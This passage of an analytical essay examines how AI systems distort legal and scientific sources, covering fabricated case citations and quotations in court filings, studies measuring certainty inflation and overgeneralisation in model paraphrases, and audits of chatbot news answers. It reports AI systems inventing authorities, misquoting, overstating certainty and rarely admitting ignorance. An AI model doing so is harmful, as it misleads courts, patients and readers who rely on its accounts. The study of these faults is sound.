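A lawyer who cites *Rowe* for the claim that late lists are harmless, without a signal before the citation, tells the judge that the court said so. She can avoid this by adding an explanatory parenthetical, a short note after the citation: "*Rowe v. Hartley* (doubting, in dictum, that a short delay forfeits the right to deduct)." The parenthetical shows how certain the court was and that its remark did not decide the case. But a parenthetical is also a paraphrase and can be wrong. Langham (2026) describes a law firm that began to require a copy of the judicial opinion behind every quotation and parenthetical after it filed documents containing AI errors.

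Most chatbot users have never seen "cf." and would learn nothing from it. A chatbot can convey the same meaning by writing, "The court did not decide this, but a similar case supports the same conclusion."

Inside a quotation, square brackets mark words the writer has changed or added, and an ellipsis marks an omission. These marks accumulate when judges quote opinions that quote other opinions. In *Noland*, the phrase "defer[s] to [the trial court's] determination of credibility of the witnesses" appears inside three sets of quotation marks.

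In 2017 Jack Metzler, an American appellate lawyer, proposed that writers remove the internal quotation marks, brackets, ellipses and citations from a quotation, adjust the capital letters, and put "(cleaned up)" after the citation. The *Noland* phrase then becomes "defers to the trial court's determination of credibility of the witnesses" (cleaned up). This is much easier to read, and few readers need to know which judge added the "s". Writers who use the label also vouch that they made these changes only for readability. Many American judges now use it, including Supreme Court justices.

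Critics complain that "(cleaned up)" requires readers to trust the person quoting. Suppose a second court quotes *Rowe* as saying that "a landlord who sends his list a few days late [keeps] the right to deduct". That court has distorted the remark by cutting "We doubt that", but the brackets at least give a careful reader reason to check the original. A lawyer then copies the sentence, removes the brackets and adds "(cleaned up)". The judges' doubt now looks like a rule stated in their own words. If she also omits the citation to *Rowe*, readers can't tell that the words started as dictum.

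Metzler's proposal for "(cleaned up)" does not permit changes that affect a quotation's meaning, but a lawyer who copies a quotation from a later court's opinion may not know that it hides such a change. "(Cleaned up)" is therefore safe only when the writer has compared the tidied quotation with the opinion it first came from. An AI system could make that comparison and link to the original passage so that readers can check the clean version against it.

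### Candour to the court

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, on which most states base their own rules, prohibits lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court. Lawyers must also correct any false statement of material fact or law they made to the court earlier. They must disclose any decision they know of in the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to their client if the other side has not mentioned it.

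If another landlord is sued after sending his tenant nothing, as Hartley did, and the tenant's lawyer has missed *Rowe*, the landlord's lawyer must tell the judge about *Rowe*. She may then argue that the judges decided it wrongly or that her client's facts differ. She need not volunteer a merely persuasive decision from another state. Sharp summarises a similar duty for English solicitors, who must raise cases and statutes they know of that are likely to have a material effect on the outcome.

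Rule 3.3 of the Model Rules bars a lawyer from knowingly making false statements to a court. "Knowingly" means with actual knowledge, although a disciplinary body may infer that knowledge from the circumstances. A lawyer who files an AI draft without opening the cases usually does not know that it misdescribes them, so she has not yet broken this ban, which on its own would give her a reason not to read the cases.

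Lawyers can be penalized for filing material they did not check, even if they did not intend to deceive. In *Noland*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to "enhance" his drafts and other AI platforms to check them, and did not read the results before filing. The California Court of Appeal accepted that he had not meant to deceive anyone, but fined him $10,000 and said that lawyers have a fundamental duty to read the authorities they cite. English barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court. Contempt of court is a more serious charge, and requires that the person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true.

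Some lawyers may not know they are relying on AI. The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI tools for research but said she might have taken account of AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges had no evidence that the invented cases she cited came from such summaries. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent, which the newspaper understood to come from an AI response to an internet search.

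Someone who has been told about an error can no longer claim ignorance of it. In the Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented propositions of law. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries' financial interests almost always align with those of the entities they serve. *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

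The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa also reports a case in which a federal prosecutor's knowledge was decisive. The prosecutor filed a document with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings, then told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without mentioning that AI had produced the errors. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour by giving that explanation.

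A language model cannot break Rule 3.3, because the rule applies to lawyers. Disciplining the person who signed the brief does not require settling whether a model knows anything. But a tenant who asks a chatbot about *Rowe* has no such person to hold responsible, and whether the AI company would be liable to her is a separate question. A fidelity duty for AI intermediaries that covered only known falsehoods would do little for her. Delaware's Rule 11, under which a lawyer certifies legal contentions after a reasonable inquiry, is a better model, because one can ask whether a system checked its description against the opinion without asking what it believed.

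The duty to disclose adverse authority has a similar gap. If a lawyer asks an AI tool for cases that favour landlords, and the tool finds *Rowe* but leaves it out, she does not know about it and has nothing to disclose. The tool should therefore report controlling decisions against her side, even when she asks only for cases that support it.

### Three kinds of error in AI-assisted filings

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. In Britain, the barrister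 Matthew Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by 28 October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

The errors fall into three main groups, which differ in what it takes to expose them.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | In *Ayinde*, a decision called *El Gendi* on housing during a review | A search finds no such case, and its citation number belongs to a dispute about business rates. |
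| Invented quotation from a real case | In *Noland*, a phrase about "frivolous litigation tactics" attributed to *Heckert v. MacDonald* | A word search finds neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" in the opinion. |
| Real case misdescribed | In *Noland*, *Peake v. Underwood*, cited as calling a repeated motion without new facts frivolous | A reader of *Peake* finds that it did concern sanctions, but for a frivolous pleading. |

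In *Noland*, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were invented, although most of the cases were real. One invented passage, attributed to *Schimmel v. Levin*, extended a statutory ban on repeated motions to motions that had first failed on procedural grounds. That statute does not appear in *Schimmel*. The argument failed because, under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Le Francois v. Goel*, a trial court is free to reconsider its earlier ruling.

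In *Ayinde*, the barrister cited five cases that did not exist. The same judgment also covers *Al-Haroun*, in which a solicitor relied on legal research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations in that case, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited for. One of the invented cases was a ruling attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who received the papers.

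Such errors also wrong the supposed authors. A New York judge, Linda Kevins, warned that they could damage the reputation of judges "whose names are falsely invoked", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The barrister in *Ayinde* maintained that her legal principles were sound and supported by other authorities. Her side compared the citations to a mislabelled tin with the right product inside. The judges replied that this missed the point. Even if the principle is good law, a court that never stated it has not endorsed it, and readers cannot use the citation to check the reasoning.

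Tools built for lawyers reduce some of these risks by retrieving real documents before they answer, but do not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* notes that leading products gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time in 2024 tests by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. The makers have since changed those products, but more recent court decisions also contain examples of errors. For 28 April 2026 alone, Charlotin lists one case with a fabricated and a misrepresented authority, where the lawyer had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and another with three fabricated cases, where the tool was Lexis+ Protégé. These entries show that the errors persisted, but they can't be used to calculate a new error rate because nobody recorded how often the tools were right.

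### Why misdescribed cases escape notice

A clerk can find out in a minute that a cited case is invented, but to show that a real case has been misdescribed, somebody has to read the opinion, work out what it decided and compare that with the brief. The result may still be arguable, because lawyers are entitled to read favourable precedents broadly. A brief that stretches *Rowe* to every late landlord might be AI error or ordinary advocacy. In *Leiske*, the lawyer could answer the complaint by insisting that his authorities were real and supported him, a defence that is not available for an invented case.

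Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) ranks invented cases as the most common error type up to December 2025, with misrepresented precedents and false quotations also frequent. In May 2026, the database listed 43 decisions for 23 April to 6 May. Of these, 36 involved invented material, 14 misrepresented cases and 9 false quotations, with many decisions in more than one group. Only one involved misrepresentation alone. AI drafts that misdescribe cases may nearly always invent some too, but it is at least as likely that an invented case prompts a judge to check the other citations, and that misdescriptions in otherwise accurate briefs go unnoticed.

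Opposing lawyers do not reliably catch false accounts of what a court decided. The defendants in *Noland* had a strong incentive to find faults in the other side's brief, yet they did not alert the court to its 21 invented quotations and seem to have learned of them from the judges. An inaccurate paraphrase would have been even harder to spot.

Robert gives 462 cases in the database for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall, and says there are not "that many cases, all things considered". The latest quarters are probably incomplete, though. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and Robert's article, which is more than the fourth-quarter count, so Charlotin was evidently still adding older decisions. And if newer models invent fewer cases but still overstate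 real ones, the database would show a fall but miss many of the remaining errors.

In *Zzaman*, a British tax case from 2025 that Sharp discusses, the appellant used AI to help write his arguments. The cases he cited were real, but none supported the points he cited them for. The tribunal advised people in his position to ask an AI tool for the specific paragraphs it relies on. Sharp's court doubted some of the tribunal's other suggestions, such as asking the tool not to answer when unsure, and insisted on checking the output against an authoritative source. Paragraph references make that check much easier; for example, a tenant who follows one to the right passage of *Rowe* will see that it begins with "We doubt".

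## What AI systems do to certainty and scope when they paraphrase

A database of court decisions contains only the errors that somebody noticed. Researchers who want to learn how often AI systems change the status of a claim have to give the systems texts to rewrite and compare every result with its source. Belem and colleagues, who reported the misread chest X-ray, made this comparison for certainty.

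### Measuring a change in certainty

Their measure, *certainty distortion*, is the share of a model's rewrites that sound more certain or less certain than the source. They define the change in a single text as

> δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

where c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. A positive δ means that the rewrite inflated the source's certainty, and a negative δ means that it deflated it. If a model rewrites 100 sentences, and 30 come out more certain and 20 less certain, its distortion rate is 50%, made up of 30% upward and 20% downward. The rate counts how many texts changed, but not by how much.

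The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge which of two texts sounded more certain, because c can't be measured directly from a sentence. They gave the model the source and the rewrite, labelled "Text A" and "Text B". It wrote out its reasons and picked one of five verdicts, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts favoured different texts, the researchers counted the pair as unchanged.

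The sources were 397 sentences stating findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the source's certainty in either direction.

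| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news rewrite | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Belem and colleagues suggest that radiology text fared better because it describes one patient, about whom a model knows nothing in advance, whereas a general scientific claim may resemble confident sentences in the model's training data. The prompts may also have contributed. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings, unlike the one for paraphrasing radiology sentences, included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which discourages models from keeping a "may" or a "suggests". The prompt for simplifying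 radiology text for patients included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation, and four of the five models changed certainty less often when simplifying than when paraphrasing.

### More inflation than deflation

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it, on both scientific and radiology text. The other two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3, raised and lowered certainty about equally often on scientific sentences. On radiology text, GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it.

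Models could raise certainty more often than they lower it because of the sources they are given, since a heavily hedged sentence has more room to become certain than doubtful, and the opposite holds for a flat assertion. The researchers therefore ranked the sources by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. On scientific text, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most hedged sentences, but the models lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. The two rates should have been similar if rewriting only pulled sentences towards moderate certainty.

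Some rewrites strengthened claims that were already firm. In a sentence about the lasting effects of a single meal, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves". In another paraphrase, it dropped a "may be" and stated outright that the happiness of having a child is strongest the first time.

### Readers who disagree and a model as judge

These figures depend on judgments of certainty, on which people often disagree. To check the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 American adults with university degrees each compare the certainty of 20 pairs of scientific sentences from a set of 240. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Earlier studies of certainty also found low agreement. So for many sentences there is no settled answer to whether the rewrite sounds more certain, and a distortion rate of 60%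 does not mean that any given reader would be misled 60% of the time.

The average over many readers is more stable, and the judge tracks it fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34 for a typical individual reader. That makes the judge a reasonable, cheap substitute for one more reader, but it doesn't make its verdict on a particular sentence reliable. In one example, a radiologist had written that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a model wrote that it was difficult to tell whether there was fluid. The judge gave the rewrite its highest score for added certainty, though the two sentences express much the same doubt. The human readers saw no radiology sentences, so nobody has checked the judge against people on that material.

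The judge also flags some changes that are not there. In a preliminary test with simpler instructions, it compared 100 scientific findings with rewordings meant to keep the same certainty, and rated nine of the rewordings as more certain and four as less certain. This 13% false-alarm rate is too low to explain a distortion rate of 75%, but it is about the same as GPT-5.4 nano's rate of 12.5% for simplified radiology. The false alarms also lean towards inflation, as the main results do, although 13 cases are too few to show how strongly.

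Most of the changes were slight. When the researchers counted only the pairs that the judge called "clearly" different, the rates for news rewrites fell from 44.3%–75.3% to 4.3%–15.6%. Four of the five models still made more clear increases than clear decreases. An older type of classifier, which scores each text separately, also gave lower rates: 28.7%–41.8% for news rewrites and 6.0%–13.0% for radiology paraphrases. That classifier had missed many deliberate increases in certainty in earlier tests, so its figures are probably too low. Read cautiously, these results suggest that the models often change certainty slightly and sometimes change it clearly. A slight increase is more serious in a possible diagnosis than in a claim about what makes models successful on social media.

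### Larger models, whole documents and repeated rewriting

The five models are mostly small, cheap versions, so Belem and colleagues also tested larger ones on news rewriting and radiology paraphrase. The table splits each rate by direction. The "lowered" figures are the published totals minus the published increases.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Radiology: raised | Radiology: lowered |
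|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

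In news rewriting, the larger Claude models inflated certainty less than the small one. Gemini 3.5 Flash inflated it as often as the smaller Gemini model. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, so a user who had learned to discount an AI system's confidence would end up less certain than the source warrants. The judge model is from the GPT-5.4 family and might be biased towards that family's writing, but the older classifier also showed GPT-5.4 mini lowering certainty in news rewrites more often than raising it.

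These rates are best treated as evidence about models in use in the first half of 2026. The companies have since released more capable models, and the results give little basis for predicting how those behave. In five of the six comparisons between a family's smallest and largest model, the largest changed certainty less often, but the difference ranged from under 2 to 19 percentage points. In the sixth, news rewriting by the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model changed certainty slightly more often.

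Users ask about whole documents more often than single sentences, so the researchers had the five original models paraphrase 500 abstracts from 2020 and summarise each in one sentence. They also had the models paraphrase and simplify the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. The judge matched each claim or sentence with its counterpart, then compared their certainty. The models changed 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims from abstracts, and raised certainty 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. For radiology reports, they changed only 2.0% to 5.0% of sentences. These lower rates do not show that documents are safer than single sentences, because an abstract contains several claims, and even a 20% chance of changing each one leaves a good chance that something in the paraphrase is wrong. No human checked how well the judge matched the claims, and the researchers present these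 results as initial evidence.

Text can also pass through AI systems more than once. A hospital's software might rephrase a radiologist's report for the patient record, and a patient might then paste that version into a chatbot. To imitate such a chain, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times. On scientific text, most of the change came in the first round. On radiology text, inflation kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. Deflation stayed roughly flat. In one chain, the text first said that small collections of fluid around the lungs "could be" there, then that they "may be present", and then that they were present. An editor who compared each version only with the one before might approve every change.

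### Broader conclusions

A paraphrase can keep the "may" and still apply a finding to too many people. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models for this fault. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of them of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles. Two researchers then coded whether each source and each summary contained a broad conclusion of any of three kinds:

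| Kind of broadening | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| To a whole category | Drug D reduced falls in 62% of the patients. | Drug D reduces falls. |
| From past to present tense | Patients who took drug D had fewer falls. | Patients who take drug D have fewer falls. |
| From a finding to advice | Drug D reduced falls. | Doctors should prescribe drug D. |

The summaries contained many cases like these constructed examples. One trial found that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

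Overall, the odds of containing a broad conclusion were twice as high for the AI summaries as for the abstracts they summarised. Llama 3.3 (70B), ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had the highest overgeneralisation rates, at 26% to 73% depending on the prompt. This rate is the percentage of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the percentage of abstracts with one. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, but 89 of Llama's summaries of them did when it received a plain request, a rate of 69%. The Claude models of the time scored between −1% and 20%, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

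Claude Haiku 4.5, however, later had one of the highest rates of changed certainty in news rewriting, so this does not show that Claude paraphrases faithfully in general. The studies used different versions and tasks, and a model can preserve scope but change certainty. There is also no simple trend over time. Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the newer models they tested generalised more than the older ones, but ChatGPT-4.5 and the Claude models were exceptions.

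For the full medical articles, the researchers also examined summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. These did not contain significantly more broad conclusions than the articles, but summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did. Compared with the expert summaries, the AI summaries had an odds ratio of 4.85 for broad conclusions (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference, just as "20 times more likely" would have overstated it for the press releases. If 30% of the expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the AI summaries at about 68%, a little over twice as many. The gap is still large, but these experts were writing for other experts, and summaries by a university press office might have contained more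 broad conclusions than theirs.

### The abstract as a yardstick

One could object that an abstract is the wrong standard for a summary, because authors often generalise too far themselves. Of the 200 abstracts in the study, 108 contained a broad conclusion, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the research supported those conclusions. Under their test, a summary therefore passes if it repeats an unsupported generalisation, but counts as deviating if it sensibly limits the claim to the people studied.

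An abstract can also be narrower than the evidence. Leading medical journals prefer to report results in the past tense, so an abstract may state that a statin "reduced" heart attacks in one trial even though many other trials have found the same effect. A summary that uses "reduces" instead is true, and probably more useful to a patient who wants to know what the drug would do for her. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are warranted and that science communication needs them.

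The objection shows that the 73% should not be read as a rate of false statements. It has less force against the study's narrower conclusion, because a user who asks what a trial found is asking about that trial. If the AI system adds what other trials show, it should present this as an addition. The comparison with experts also avoids part of the problem, because the experts were summarising the full article. Their summaries had to be useful to practising doctors, and they did not significantly broaden the article's conclusions.

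The change of tense is the least convincing of the three faults. "The researchers found that drug D reduces falls" is an ordinary way to report a result that was stated in the past tense, and many readers would notice no difference. Turning a finding into advice is much more serious, so a single rate that counts both equally is a poor measure of how much harm the summaries could do.

### Temperature and instructions

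The two studies appear to give opposite advice about a setting called *temperature*. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, and choosing one. At a higher temperature, it chooses less likely words more often. At temperature 0, it always chooses the most likely one, a method called *greedy decoding*.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a low temperature because summaries generated at temperature 0 had 76% lower odds of containing a broad conclusion than those generated at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20% compared with sampling at temperature 1, mostly by inflating certainty more.

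Both results could be right, because the studies measured different faults in different models. Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token, which may not be the most faithful one. A low temperature will preserve scope if the most likely way to summarise an abstract is to repeat its past-tense conclusion, but it will inflate certainty more consistently if the most likely opening for a news sentence is "Researchers have discovered". Neither study tested this explanation, which would require measuring both faults in the same outputs. Until a study does, developers have no good reason to treat temperature 0 as the faithful setting, and most chatbot users cannot change the temperature.

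The studies also seem to disagree about whether asking for accuracy helps. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's overgeneralisation rate on medical abstracts rose from 26% with a plain request to 67% with the accuracy instruction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. The researchers compare the overall increase to what happens when people are told not to think of a pink elephant, but offer this only as a possibility to test.

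Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their scientific tasks, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the original degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation about equally, and only the instruction about certainty brought them close to balance.

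In the paraphrases, inflation fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while deflation fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%. The two errors are now about equally common, so they might cancel out in the average certainty of a large batch of paraphrases. But a patient reads only one, and it may still overstate or understate the certainty of its source.

The difference between the instructions probably matters. A model can broaden "reduced falls in these patients" to "reduces falls" without writing anything that looks inaccurate, so a ban on inaccuracies gives it little guidance. An instruction to preserve certainty specifies what to keep. Specificity cannot be the whole explanation, because the general instructions in the later study also helped somewhat. A useful next test would be an equally specific instruction about scope, such as "keep the population, the dose and the duration". Even when told to preserve certainty,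 models changed it in about two in five rewrites, so more reliable protection would have to come from checking the output or changing how developers train the models.

### Edits that change the conclusion

People also ask AI systems to correct their own writing, where they have even more reason to expect the meaning to stay the same. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from improving the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

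The researchers compared drafts by converting each into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings were close together. The students' revisions moved their drafts a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. Even edits limited to grammar or necessary corrections produced sizeable shifts. The comments may have prompted some content changes, but the students had the same comments and changed less.

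Distances of this kind cannot show whether a text became more certain, more formal or simply different. In one published example, a student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, removed "perhaps". It also reversed the reason, changing it to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

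The models also cut pronouns by 31% to 56% when asked for minimal edits. The count doesn't show which phrases disappeared, but "I think", "we found" and "we judge" all contain pronouns, so cutting pronouns may also remove attributions, as the editing of the Iraq White Paper did.

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who let a model write much of the essay took a neutral position 69% more often than those who had no access to one. Heavy AI use was associated here with weaker claims, not stronger ones. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

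### Answers about the news

An AI system that answers a question about the news has to find, choose and combine sources, so it can go wrong in more ways than one that rewrites a sentence. The largest test of such answers among the studies here is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

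They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, while the other three ranged from 30% to 37%. The journalists did not count changes in certainty or scope separately, but several of the errors they describe are of this kind.

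Perplexity told a Czech user that the law prohibits surrogacy, when Czech law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it. ChatGPT called Marine Le Pen's situation a turning point in French politics without attributing that judgment to anyone, which a reporter would normally do. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. A British union leader had complained of "savage pay cuts", and Perplexity put "drastic pay reductions" inside the quotation marks.

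The broadcasters were also struck by how rarely the systems admitted that they did not know, declining to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation where a good reporter would have explained the limits of what was known. In a companion toolkit, the EBU and BBC list an over-confident tone as a separate error.

The raters worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the systems were using, so they may have been stricter than an ordinary reader, and they did not rate answers by human writers for comparison. But such strictness cannot easily explain the improvement since the BBC's first test. Among answers rated by the BBC alone, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share that failed to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The methods differed somewhat,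 so the comparison is rough, and the samples were modest, at 362 and 237 answers.

The October 2025 figures were still the ones in circulation in July 2026, when the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for accuracy, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports. Those figures describe products that were by then more than a year old. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports a related finding from other tests, that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgment.

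### Why the changes happen

Researchers have proposed several causes, with uneven evidence. Genre conventions explain part of the result for news. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed certainty in 48.1% of scientific paraphrases but 74.8% of news rewrites, often by adding phrases such as "Scientists have discovered". Science journalism uses such phrases often, and press releases had often exaggerated the research before journalists saw it, so a model that imitates the genre would learn to exaggerate too.

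But the models changed certainty more often than the journalists did. Belem and colleagues' measure detected changed certainty in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences that matched the same findings, against 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because journalists could read the whole paper and the models saw only one sentence. The researchers also kept only news sentences that people had rated as close matches for the finding, which may have excluded some of the worst human distortions. News conventions don't explain why the models changed certainty when asked for a plain paraphrase.

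Compression is a second cause, because a model that shortens a sentence may drop its hedges. Shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty. But even in news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models raised certainty about half the time by replacing cautious words with confident ones of similar length.

When AI systems summarize longer texts, they can also drop limitations that appear late. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that AI summaries resembled the beginning of a text slightly more than its middle or end. The differences were small, and the material included product reviews and news interviews rather than scientific papers, so this is only weak evidence about how summaries treat a paper's final paragraphs.

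A model might also strengthen the claims it treats as true and weaken the others. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking models how much they agreed with each scientific claim and comparing the answers with the changes in certainty. They found almost no relationship (a rank correlation of about −0.1). Prior belief is therefore not the main cause of the changes, unless a model's answers about its beliefs are a poor guide to how it writes.

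Models may change a claim's scope because of how they treat *generics*, unquantified statements about a whole category such as "statins reduce heart attacks". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions in different wordings to 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople judged the generic versions more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. The models rated them highest of all, though the researchers had predicted that laypeople would.

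If a model associates generic statements with strong evidence and wide application, it has a poor basis for noticing that "drug D reduces falls" is broader than the trial behind it. However, the experiment tested how models rate sentences, not how they write them, so the link to their summaries is a conjecture. The finding about laypeople doesn't depend on that link. A scientist may mean a generic statement modestly, but a patient who reads the same words in an AI summary is likely to take them as a claim about nearly everyone.

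The last candidate is *preference training*, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer confident answers, a model may learn to remove doubt. Belem and colleagues cite research by Kaitlyn Zhou and others, who found that models began to favour confident wording after such training and that human raters penalised uncertainty. But that research concerned models' own answers to questions, and a model trained to word those confidently would not necessarily remove a radiologist's doubt from a paraphrase. Peters and Chin-Yee favour a similar explanation. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models, but a single model that differs from the rest in many ways is weak support.

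Preference training is a plausible explanation because it could account for inflation across tasks in different genres. However, two models that had been through this general kind of training fit the explanation less well. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in news rewrites twice as often as it raised it, and Llama 3.3 showed a milder version of the same pattern on radiology. Researchers could test the explanation by giving the same rewriting tasks to a model before and after its preference training and comparing how often each version inflates.

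## Who owes the duty, to whom, and why

A lawyer owes candour to the court because her profession demands it, and an interpreter swears an oath. The company behind a chatbot has no such role. It could accept every measurement of changed certainty and scope and still ask why it should do anything about them. One answer starts from the fact that people rely on paraphrases:

1. Readers take a paraphrase as evidence of what the source says, and they rarely check it.
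2. When a paraphrase changes a claim's epistemic status, it changes what readers believe or do.
3. Anyone who invites people to rely on a statement must take reasonable care that it does not mislead them.

If all three premises are true, an AI intermediary has to preserve a claim's status or warn the reader where it has changed.

### How often readers check

Readers seem to give an AI answer the authority of the source it names. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. Trust in an answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the cited source, about 25% when they were neutral about it, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. The project was run by a publishers' association with an interest in this result. But if people regarded the answer as the chatbot's own opinion, the source's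 reputation should have mattered much less.

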